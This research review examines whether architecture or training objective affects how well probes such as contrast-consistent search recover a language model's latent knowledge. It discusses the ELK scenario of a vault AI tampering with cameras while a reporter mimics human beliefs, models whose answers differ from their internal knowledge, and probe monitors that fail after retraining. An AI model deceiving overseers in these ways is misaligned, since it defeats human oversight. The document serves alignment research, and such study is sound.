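# Does Architecture or Training Objective Determine How Recoverable a Model's Latent Knowledge Is?

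## What it means to recover a model's latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a language model holds in its weights, or computes while it processes a text, whether or not its answer expresses that information. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital even though its internal computations still identify Canberra as the capital. If a model's answers can differ from the information it holds, anyone deciding whether to trust it will want a way to read that information directly. Researchers have built several methods for doing this, and how well they work varies from model to model. This variation could come from the network's architecture, the pretraining objective, the pretraining text, or the later training that turned the model into an assistant.

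### Layers, objectives and later training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer adds to the vector it receives. An attention step brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the hidden state at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Information can therefore appear at one layer and be much harder to find at another, so researchers have to specify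 the layer and token for every measurement.

Architecture here mostly means which tokens the attention step can reach. In an encoder, every token can attend to the whole input, while in a decoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An encoder-decoder uses an encoder to process the input and a decoder to write the output, with the decoder also attending to the encoder's vectors. These differences affect where a model can represent what it knows. Given the sentence "Paris is the capital of Italy," an encoder could represent the falsehood at any token, but a decoder can do so only at the end of the sentence, because its hidden state at "Paris" is computed without access to "Italy."

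The two common pretraining objectives correspond to the decoder and encoder architectures. The GPT models, which are decoders, learned by causal language modelling, in which the model predicts each token from the tokens to its left. BERT, the best-known encoder, learned by masked language modelling, in which developers hide a fraction of the tokens, often 15%, and the model predicts them from the tokens on both sides.

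Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference tuning, which pushes it towards answers that people, or a reward model that imitates their judgements, prefer. Preference tuning uses either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It ordinarily scores only what the model writes, so any changes it makes to the hidden states are side effects.

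The effects of architecture and training objective are hard to separate because the two usually change together. This is partly because next-token prediction is trivial if a token can see its successor, so causal modelling needs the decoder's restricted attention. When latent knowledge is easier to recover from an encoder than from a decoder, the cause could be the encoder's bidirectional attention, its masked-token objective, or neither. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) point out in *Seq vs Seq* that earlier comparisons used models with different sizes, training recipes and data. Their own pairs of encoders and decoders share all of these, but still differ in both attention pattern and objective.

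The effects of architecture and training objective can be studied separately. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained six combinations of the two, each with about 5 billion parameters or more, and tested them on tasks without giving examples. Straight after pretraining, decoders trained on next-token prediction did best. After further fine-tuning on many tasks, models with a full view of their input and a masked objective did best. The study measured performance and did not try to read hidden states, so the result does not directly apply to recoverability, but it suggests that later training can reverse a difference produced by pretraining.

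### The problem of the reporter

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the modern version of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that runs the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. At the system's core is a predictor that takes the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose predicted video people would rate well.

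Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict a doctored video correctly, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the doctoring would happen. To get at that information, the designers attach a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on human answers, using only scenes simple enough for people to judge confidently.

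At least two kinds of reporter fit this training data. What Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator puts the predictor's own representation of the scene into human terms. The human simulator instead predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer on every scene that people judge correctly, so they have the same training loss. They differ only where people would be fooled, which is where the reporter was supposed to help. If the human labellers sometimes err, training favours the simulator because it reproduces their errors.

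This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would find the simulator or the direct translator, and they grant that direct translation might be the more natural solution, since the predictor already represents the scene. ARC's announcement of the report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Which solution training finds is an empirical question. Experimenters can study it by building models for which they know the right answer independently, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) did with models built to err in some contexts.

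A classifier trained on a few thousand true and false sentences is a small reporter, and it faces the same difficulty as in the vault example. If people wrote the labels, "true" and "what people believe" coincide throughout the training set, so a perfect score there can't show which one the classifier has learned. Some researchers have tried to do without labels, for instance with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values.

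### Recoverability as a score

The standard tool is the linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, adds a constant, and treats the result as a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true. Experimenters fit the weights to labelled examples. Geometrically, the probe picks a direction in the space of hidden states and measures how far along it each state lies.

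Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, turns this into a definition of recoverability:

Recov(I; Z) = AUROC(f(I), Z)

I stands for the hidden states from several layers, joined into one vector, at the last position of the prompt, just before the model picks its first output token. The function f is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It is a linear probe that converts its score into a probability. Z is the property of interest, which in Vera's experiments is whether the model's eventual answer will be correct. The definition works equally well when Z is the truth of a statement.

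Vera takes two precautions against leakage between the training and test questions. First, it assigns 60% of the questions to training, 20% to choosing the strength of the penalty and 20% to the final test, and keeps all versions of a question (such as those with and without an instruction to think step by step) in the same set. Otherwise the probe could score well by recognising questions from training. Second, it shuffles the training labels at random and refits the probe. If the test score stays above 0.5, information is leaking from the training set to the test set. In Vera's check, the score was close to chance.

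Each of Vera's settings has 200 questions, which leaves 120 for training, but each question is represented by tens of thousands of numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, a linear probe can perfectly separate almost any labelling of its training set, even a random one, so only the test score is informative. That score is still imprecise with 40 test questions. If half of the 40 answers are correct, a probe with no predictive power will score between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of draws.

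One of Vera's observations shows both the appeal of the measure and its limits. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test unrelated to the research group ARC, asking Qwen-2.5-7B to reason step by step lowered its accuracy, yet the probe's AUROC was high. Vera interprets this as an informative internal signal that the model didn't use in its final choice. That may be right, but a probe can also predict success by detecting how hard the question is, and an internal state can show that the model is likely to fail without containing the right answer.

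### Why it is not enough that the information is there

Asking whether the hidden state contains the information at all is simpler than using a probe, but it tells us almost nothing about the model because the answer is nearly always yes.

Once the weights are fixed, a hidden state is a function of the input. Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another by their mutual information, written I(Y; X), and a basic theorem, the data-processing inequality, sets a ceiling on it. For an input X, a label Y and a hidden state h(X),

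I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Processing a sentence can lose information about the label but cannot add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that if different sentences always produce different states, no information is lost either, so BERT's states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

Earlier work had to assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves this for standard decoders. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different hidden states at the last token, and any finite amount of ordinary gradient training preserves this. Billions of comparisons across six models turned up no collisions. Collisions can occur if, for example, the weights are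 rounded to coarse values or two words are deliberately given the same vector, but these cases fall outside the usual training setup that the theorem covers.

The last hidden state of an untrained decoder with random weights identifies the prompt. Given the world as it is, whether a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true depends only on the sentence. The hidden state therefore has full mutual information with the truth of any sentence given as a prompt, but nobody would say that the network knows geography.

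What the untrained network lacks is a form that anyone could use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this exact by limiting the observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to apply. Write H_V(Y | X) for the lowest average surprise about Y (the average of −log of the probability given to the right answer) that any rule in V reaches when it sees X, and H_V(Y | ∅) for the lowest it reaches when it sees nothing. The usable information is the difference:

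I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is small, the two can differ. The paper's example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text but almost no usable information for someone who cannot break the code. Decryption adds usable information without adding mutual information, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Similarly, training a network cannot make the hidden state carry more information about a sentence's truth than the sentence already does, but it can make that information accessible to a linear rule. A probe's AUROC is closely related to usable information with V set to linear rules, although it depends only on the ranking of the scores and not on the probabilities.

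A probe can also mislead by learning the task itself rather than revealing what the model has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a test for this. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a recurrent model that preceded BERT, on part-of-speech tagging and on a control task. The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which the word keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity (26.0 points for the linear probe, 4.5 for the other).

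Control tasks measure how well a probe can score through recognition alone, which Vera's shuffled labels cannot do. Shuffling leaves no rule connecting the training items to the test items, so every properly tested probe fails. A control task connects them with an arbitrary rule, which a probe can follow by recognizing the items. ELMo's first layer beat its second on raw accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 points to 26.0, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is which. Two architectures could differ in the same way, so control tasks also matter for comparisons between models. The method is still used in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which gives all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning one random label and subtracts the control probe's AUROC from the real probe's.

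Pimentel and colleagues dispute the whole approach. They see no difference between a representation encoding a property and a probe learning to predict it. They also argue that memorising is a large part of knowing a language, and that the strongest available probe gives the best estimate of the information. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the field as still divided. It reports results for a linear decoder first, then for progressively larger ones, and treats each result as relative to the decoder used.

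The right probe seems to depend on the claim being tested. Someone who claims that a model holds a fact in usable form should show it with a simple probe and a control. Someone who claims that a fact is gone needs a much more powerful probe, since a weak one can miss a fact that is still there. Barez and colleagues call it a misuse of probing to conclude that information is absent because a probe scores poorly, or that the model uses the information because a probe scores well. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

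### Hidden, moved or destroyed

Suppose a probe can reliably tell true statements from false ones using a base model's hidden states, and the developers then train the model further. A hidden state with only two numbers is enough to show the main ways this can affect the probe.

Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n and m be random numbers independent of t. Before the further training, the model's state is (t, n), so a probe that reads the first number has an AUROC of 1. The probe is frozen if the experimenter applies it unchanged after that training, and refitted if the experimenter retrains it on the new states.

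| What the further training does | New state | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the answers | (t, n) | 1 | 1 |
| Moves truth to the second axis | (n, t) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flips the sign of truth | (−t, n) | 0 | 1 |
| Removes truth from the state | (n, m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Telling the cases apart requires the frozen probe, a refitted probe and the model's answers. The frozen probe scores 0.5 whether truth has moved to the other axis or vanished, and a refitted probe alone can't show that the old monitor has stopped working. When the sign flips, the frozen probe gets everything wrong. That is worse for an overseer than random guessing, but reversing the probe's predictions fixes it completely.

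Information is hidden if a probe finds it but the model's answers do not express it. It has moved if a refitted probe finds it but the frozen one does not. A flipped sign counts as moved. Information is destroyed if no probe, question or short retraining tried so far has recovered it.

The last definition is deliberately stricter than the bottom row of the table. A hidden state can lose the truth while the weights still hold the fact, because this particular prompt no longer triggers the computation that would retrieve it, though another wording might. A very powerful probe can't settle the matter alone either. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the state still identifies the prompt, so a large enough probe with enough labelled examples could reconstruct the sentence and learn the geography itself.

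Real changes are rarely as clean as a quarter turn, and a frozen probe's AUROC may barely fall when the truth direction rotates by less. If both numbers have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the truth direction rotates by an angle θ, the frozen probe's AUROC is Φ(√2 · cos θ / 0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.998 with no rotation, 0.977 at 45 degrees and 0.92 at 60 degrees, so a high frozen score is poor evidence that the direction hasn't changed. AUROC is also unaffected by any shift that applies equally to all states. In the noiseless example, adding 3 to the first number of every state leaves the ranking perfect, but a monitor with its threshold at zero will then pass every statement as true.

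Both movement and loss occur in real networks. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes probes that lost accuracy as training continued, although the information survived. A linear map plus a shift, fitted without labels to pairs of old and new states, restored the old probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone undid only about half of the drift, so the two-axis picture is somewhat too simple. The same paper also reports a collapse where freshly trained probes lost accuracy too, and concludes that the information was gone. Under the definitions used here, that result rules out a simple move but does not yet establish destruction. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), probes that separate reasoning from factual recall were nearly perfect both before and after reinforcement learning, although the separating direction changed substantially.

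How recoverable a model's knowledge appears can also depend on which token position is probed. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on information about who wrote a text. Probe performance changed little at the tokens of the text itself. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, probes trained and tested on the same version still worked, but in four of six model families they did worse after post-training on at least one of the collections of texts tested.

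Claiming that a model has lost knowledge therefore requires a wide search. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a network on an artificial grammar with some rules deleted, then probed for traces of those rules at the input and after every layer, and reported the best score. Picking the best score on the test data overstates how well the probe does, which is the right bias here because it makes loss harder to show. Even if the probe fails at every layer, the weights might still be able to produce the knowledge. The remaining test is to retrain the model briefly on some of the lost facts and see whether the others come back too.

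## One unsupervised probe on six encoders and decoders

Comparing how recoverable knowledge is from different kinds of network requires a method that works on all of them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) applied contrast-consistent search (CCS) to two encoders, one decoder and three encoder-decoders. They wanted to find a truth direction without human labels, not to compare architectures, but their results are an early example of one probe used on all three designs.

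### Finding a direction without labels

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. For each question, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which. The experimenter then records the model's hidden state at the last token of each text, φ(x⁺) for "Yes" and φ(x⁻) for "No".

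The two states differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because the texts end in different words. To remove the second difference, CCS centres the two groups separately. If μ⁺ is the average of all the "Yes" states and μ⁻ the average of all the "No" states, the centred states are

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

A linear probe then turns each centred state into a probability that the text is true, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

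L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss pushes the two probabilities to sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

Suppose the probe reads a single number from the hidden state, with θ = 1 and b = 0. Over the whole dataset this number averages 5 in the "Yes" states and −5 in the "No" states, and for the question about cats it is 7 and −6.5. Without centring, the probe would give "Yes" a probability near 1 and "No" a probability near 0, on this question and on most others. Its loss would be almost zero even though it had only learned to detect the word "Yes". Centring subtracts the averages and leaves 2 and −1.5, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.18. The consistency loss is (0.88 − 0.82)², or about 0.004, and the confidence loss is 0.18², or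 about 0.03. The total is roughly 0.04, against 0.25 for a probe that gives 0.5 to both. CCS then averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to get 0.85, so its answer is "Yes".

Setting θ to −1 changes the probabilities to 0.12 and 0.82. The loss is, if anything, slightly lower, but the answer becomes "No". CCS sorts the questions into two groups but can't determine which group is which. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments on the test set and kept the better one, which uses a little information from the labels. This also raises the chance baseline, since coin-flip answers to 400 questions would average about 52% under this rule. They point out that conjunctions could identify the groups without labels. If two statements fall in opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" must produce a false statement. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used this kind of logic in *Surely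 You’re Lying, Mr. Model* to make the method fully unsupervised.

Labels also play a role in choosing the data. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct about half the time. If "Yes" were always correct, every "Yes" state would come from a true text, and subtracting the average "Yes" state would remove information about truth as well as about the word. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that unbalanced data can make the method fail.

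### The six models

The tests covered ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. Burns and colleagues used 1,000 examples from most of them, 60% to fit the probe and 40% to test it, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. They compared CCS with the model's own answers, after shifting the decision threshold so that each answer came out equally often. They also trained a logistic regression on the same hidden states with the correct labels, and treated its accuracy as a ceiling for CCS.

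RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders descended from BERT, and GPT-J is a decoder trained to predict the next token. T5 is an encoder-decoder. UnifiedQA is T5 trained further on question answering, and T0 is a related model trained further on many tasks written as prompts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Design | Further training | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe with labels |
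|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Encoder | Sentence-pair inference | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | Sentence-pair inference | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | Decoder | None | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | None | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | Encoder-decoder | Question answering | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | Encoder-decoder | Many prompted tasks | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

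Scores in the CCS column don't group by architecture. The two encoders are 16.4 points apart, while RoBERTa, an encoder, and GPT-J, a decoder, are 0.4 points apart. That gap is well within the standard error, which Burns and colleagues put at no more than 0.8 points. T5 and UnifiedQA have the same architecture, but question-answering training separates them by 10.6 points. Other differences between these models can matter at least as much as architecture.

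The gaps between models are smaller when the probe is trained with labels. UnifiedQA beats GPT-J by 20.4 points with CCS but by only 11.7 with labels. T5 trails DeBERTa by 7 points with CCS but nearly matches it with labels (84.6 to 86.1). A labelled probe can find a weak direction if it separates the classes, whereas CCS needs a prominent one. CCS accuracy therefore depends partly on how prominent the truth direction is, and a model can score badly with CCS even when its states hold nearly as much usable information as another model's.

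### Why the table can't settle the question

The models differ in size and pretraining text as well as architecture. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and T5 has 11 billion, while both encoders are considerably smaller.

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned both encoders, but not the other models, on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. They did this because encoders don't readily answer questions without further training. Judging implication is close to judging truth, so the fine-tuning could have made a truth direction easier to find. A test on Amazon product reviews suggests that it isn't essential. CCS reached 93.7% with a DeBERTa that had only masked-language pretraining, and about 94% with the fine-tuned version. The pretrained-only model's own output was correct only 71.6% of the time. But this is a single dataset,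 and it tests only whether a review is positive. A masked objective might produce a direction for sentiment without producing one for factual truth.

T0 had trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples, so Burns and colleagues left it out of their averages. It is also the only model whose own answers clearly beat CCS, by 12.9 points. A probe fitted to one dataset at a time missed much of the knowledge that T0 showed in its answers. Fitting a single probe to all ten datasets raised the probe's score on T0 to 84.8%.

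The three encoder-decoder models also differ in which half Burns and colleagues probed. They tried the final states of both halves and used whichever generally gave the lower CCS loss. For T5 and UnifiedQA they gave the encoder the question and answer together and ignored the decoder, so those two scores come from states that can draw on the whole input, like the scores for RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The T0 score comes from its decoder, which can still use the encoder's representation of the question. GPT-J is therefore the only model without any bidirectional processing, and one decoder-only model is too few to represent the whole class.

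GPT-J's score may also reflect how the experimenters applied the method. They probed every model at its last layer, which in a decoder feeds directly into the prediction of the next token. Bashkansky and colleagues studied why CCS does poorly on models that predict the next token, and improved its performance on them. A fairer test of architecture needs matched models, like the pairs that Weller and colleagues built.

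### A prompt that lowers the output but not the probe

The same study makes a more informative comparison within a single model. Burns and colleagues put absurd questions and answers before each prompt. In one, the square root of a banana is 42, and in another, a telescope works because the eye emits beams that reflect back into it. They hoped a model would imitate the false answers while its internal states still tracked the truth.

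The prefix barely changed the output of most models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on its encoder states rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. In the terms used earlier, the prefix hid some of the knowledge. When Burns and colleagues ran CCS on UnifiedQA's decoder states instead, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the answers.

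Both cases use the same weights, training data and prompts, so differences between models don't confound the comparison. But the two halves differ both in their distance from the output and in which tokens each token can attend to. Burns and colleagues favour distance as the explanation, because CCS also did better on middle layers than on late ones in T5 and UnifiedQA.

It is less clear that UnifiedQA was imitating falsehoods. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the strange prompt itself may have lowered accuracy. On film reviews, the prefix made the model favour words and numbers unrelated to sentiment. That looks more like confusion than like having the right answer and giving the wrong one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* is a closer match to the second case because it applies unsupervised probes to models trained to answer falsely.

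### Other features satisfy the losses too

Burns and colleagues had some evidence that CCS finds something general. A probe fitted to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy when they applied it to the other datasets, about as good as fitting a new probe to each. They argued that the losses pick out truth because it has a logical structure few other features share.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this argument fails. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score while reporting only whether each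 question has the property.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. It uses a corrected confidence loss that rewards probabilities near 1 as much as those near 0. Replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p on any set of questions leaves this loss unchanged but flips the probe's answers to those questions. So for any probe and any pattern of answers, some probe with the same loss produces that pattern.

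The theorems don't show that CCS will learn such a probe in practice, because a linear probe may be unable to compute whether the number of letters is even, and training may favour some directions over others. But the theorems do show that if CCS finds truth, it does so because of which features happen to be prominent in the model's states, not because of the logic of the losses.

Farquhar and colleagues then made other features prominent. In one experiment they gave models film reviews and inserted a randomly chosen opinion, "positive" or "negative", from a character called Alice. CCS on Chinchilla, a decoder with 70 billion parameters, mostly recovered Alice's opinion and did poorly on the sentiment of the review. They note that the probe could be detecting whether the word at the end of the prompt matches the word in her opinion, rather than a representation of what Alice believes. Logistic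 regression with the correct labels still worked well, so the information about the review's sentiment was still there.

In the Alice experiment, one mention of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead CCS on T5, but not on T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of the same 11-billion-parameter model with instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on tasks written as instructions). Farquhar and colleagues used five mentions to get a clear effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, and they suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. Like T5 and UnifiedQA, these two models gave different results despite sharing an architecture.

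### Two attempts to improve the method

An inserted word or opinion can mislead CCS even though it appears in both halves of a contrast pair and ought to cancel out. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. It is easiest to see in another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, which added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

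Suppose one number in the hidden state depends on both the added word and the answer. It is +1 for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. It averages zero over the "Yes" states and zero over the "No" states, so centring doesn't change it. The two halves of every pair have opposite values, so a probe that reads this number can be perfectly consistent and confident by answering "Yes" to every "Banana" question and "No" to every "Shed" question.

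The remedy is to centre the "Banana" and "Shed" questions separately. Within the "Banana" group every "Yes" state has the value +1, so subtracting the group's average leaves zero. The truth signal remains, because some questions in each group have the answer "Yes" and others "No". An experimenter won't usually know what the distracting feature is, so Laurito and colleagues find the groups automatically. They average the two states in each pair, which should cancel out truth, and run a clustering algorithm on the averages.

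On Mistral-7B, a decoder, clustering raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% in a random-word experiment, where a labelled probe reached 94%. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, accuracy rose from 56% to 77%, against 85% for the labelled probe. The original problem was somewhat milder in these tests than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. However, clustering did not reduce the effect of prompt wording. On a set of claims that includes common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt introduced a careful professor, and both scores were essentially the same with clustering. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

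Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one loss at a time to see what each contributes. On statements about which country a city is in, the confidence loss alone gave 98% accuracy and the consistency loss alone gave 70%. Besides ruling out answers of 0.5, the confidence loss draws the probe towards directions along which the hidden states vary a lot. In contrast pairs, the feature that differs within each pair often lies along such a direction. This fits a result in the original paper, where taking the direction of greatest variation in the differences between paired states averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS.

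Schouten and Bloem replaced the two losses with a single quantity. In one version of their method, the best direction is the unit vector n that makes the following sum as negative as possible, using the centred states:

Σ (n·φ̃(x⁺)) (n·φ̃(x⁻))

A pair contributes a large negative amount when its two halves have values far from zero with opposite signs. The question about cats, with values of 2 and −1.5, contributes −3. Finding n is an eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve exactly without a random starting point. The method matched CCS on datasets where CCS was reliable. Where the accuracy of CCS depended on its random starting point, the new method's accuracy was generally between that of the best and worst CCS runs.

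It also ranks directions by a number that measures how strongly each separates the pairs. If one number is much larger than the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. On COPA, a test that asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two numbers stood out. The top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as gracious or hungry guests, and was little better than chance at picking the right answer. The second picked the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. A low CCS score on COPA was therefore poor evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. But finding out which direction was which required labels and reading examples.

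### Harmful and safe statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applied CCS to newer models and compared encoders with decoders directly. It tested 16 models, from BERT to Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". Many of these statements are value judgements, so the probe targets something broader than factual truth.

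Adding "Yes" and "No" to both statements gives four texts, and CCS gives each a probability. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one. Accepting the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. The first metric, polar consistency, measures departures from this:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

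It is near zero when the four probabilities agree and negative when the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts favour different statements. The second metric, the contradiction index, is higher when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Sadiekh and colleagues give the example of a probe with s⁺ = 0.92, s⁻ = 0.08, h⁺ = 0.11 and h⁻ = 0.89. Its polar consistency is about 0.001 and its contradiction index about 0.17, both good scores. But a probe that favors the harmful statements can score almost as well, at 0.003 and 0.20, so the sign problem of CCS remains. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything also has a polar consistency of exactly zero, so neither score is very informative without the probe's accuracy.

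Encoders and decoders had nearly the same median scores, differing by 0.009 in accuracy, 0.016 in polar consistency and 0.023 in the contradiction index. Encoder scores varied less from layer to layer, which Sadiekh and colleagues attribute to bidirectional attention.

That explanation is hard to accept on this evidence. Judging by the layer counts, the comparison covers only the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. CCS mostly failed in those models, with only 19% of their layers reaching an accuracy of 62.5%, and scores can be stable because they are all close to chance. The comparison also includes three encoder-decoders listed under the names of BERT checkpoints. BERT is an encoder, so more than a third of the "decoder" layers seem to come from a model that never learned to predict the next token. The experimenters also read encoders at the first token and decoders at the last.

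The larger models, all decoders, gave clearer results, with 52% of layers reaching the same accuracy. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This changed both metrics by about 0.3 on average in these models, so the probe was responding to the meaning of the negation and not just to an extra word.

Among the larger models, the versions with instruction or safety tuning separated harmful from safe statements more accurately than the base versions. Both metrics were also lower and varied less. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and of Gemma 2 share their architecture and pretraining, so comparing them is better controlled than comparing encoders with decoders. The result is consistent with CCS being more accurate on UnifiedQA than on T5. However, the tuned group includes Llama Guard, which Meta trained specifically to recognise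 harmful content. The instruct models had both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, so either could be the cause. Sadiekh and colleagues fitted a new probe to every layer of every model, so a probe fitted to the base version of Llama 3 might still fail on the instruct version, even if the distinction is easier to find there.

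## Encoders and decoders trained on matched data

Sadiekh and colleagues found almost no difference between encoders and decoders when they probed for harmful statements. Wang, Ding and Zou (2025), in *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information*, found a clear difference when they tried to recover the words of the input, which are simpler. They concluded that encoders preserve more information about a text than decoders do. This is probably the strongest case for an effect of architecture on recoverability, but their models also differ in size, training text and objective. Two other groups have trained encoders and decoders on identical text, which removes some of these differences.

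### Reading the input back out

Wang, Ding and Zou call their measure token-level recoverability. Take a sentence S with tokens t₁ to tₙ, and write E for the hidden states that feed the model's output layer. Then

P_rec(S, E) = max_f (1/n) Σᵢ P[f(E)ᵢ = tᵢ],

where f can be any function that guesses the tokens from the states. P_rec is the share of tokens that the best possible guesser gets right.

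Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this share into a minimum amount of mutual information. Suppose someone guesses a token from the states and then finds out whether the guess was right. Finding out resolves at most H_b(P) bits of uncertainty, where H_b(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). If the guess was right, no uncertainty remains. If it was wrong, the token is one of the |V| − 1 others in the vocabulary, which leaves at most log(|V| − 1) bits. Wang, Ding and Zou assume that all tokens are equally likely, so each one carries log |V| bits to begin with. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty gives, for a large vocabulary,

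average I(tᵢ; E) ≥ P_rec log(|V| − 1) − H_b(P_rec).

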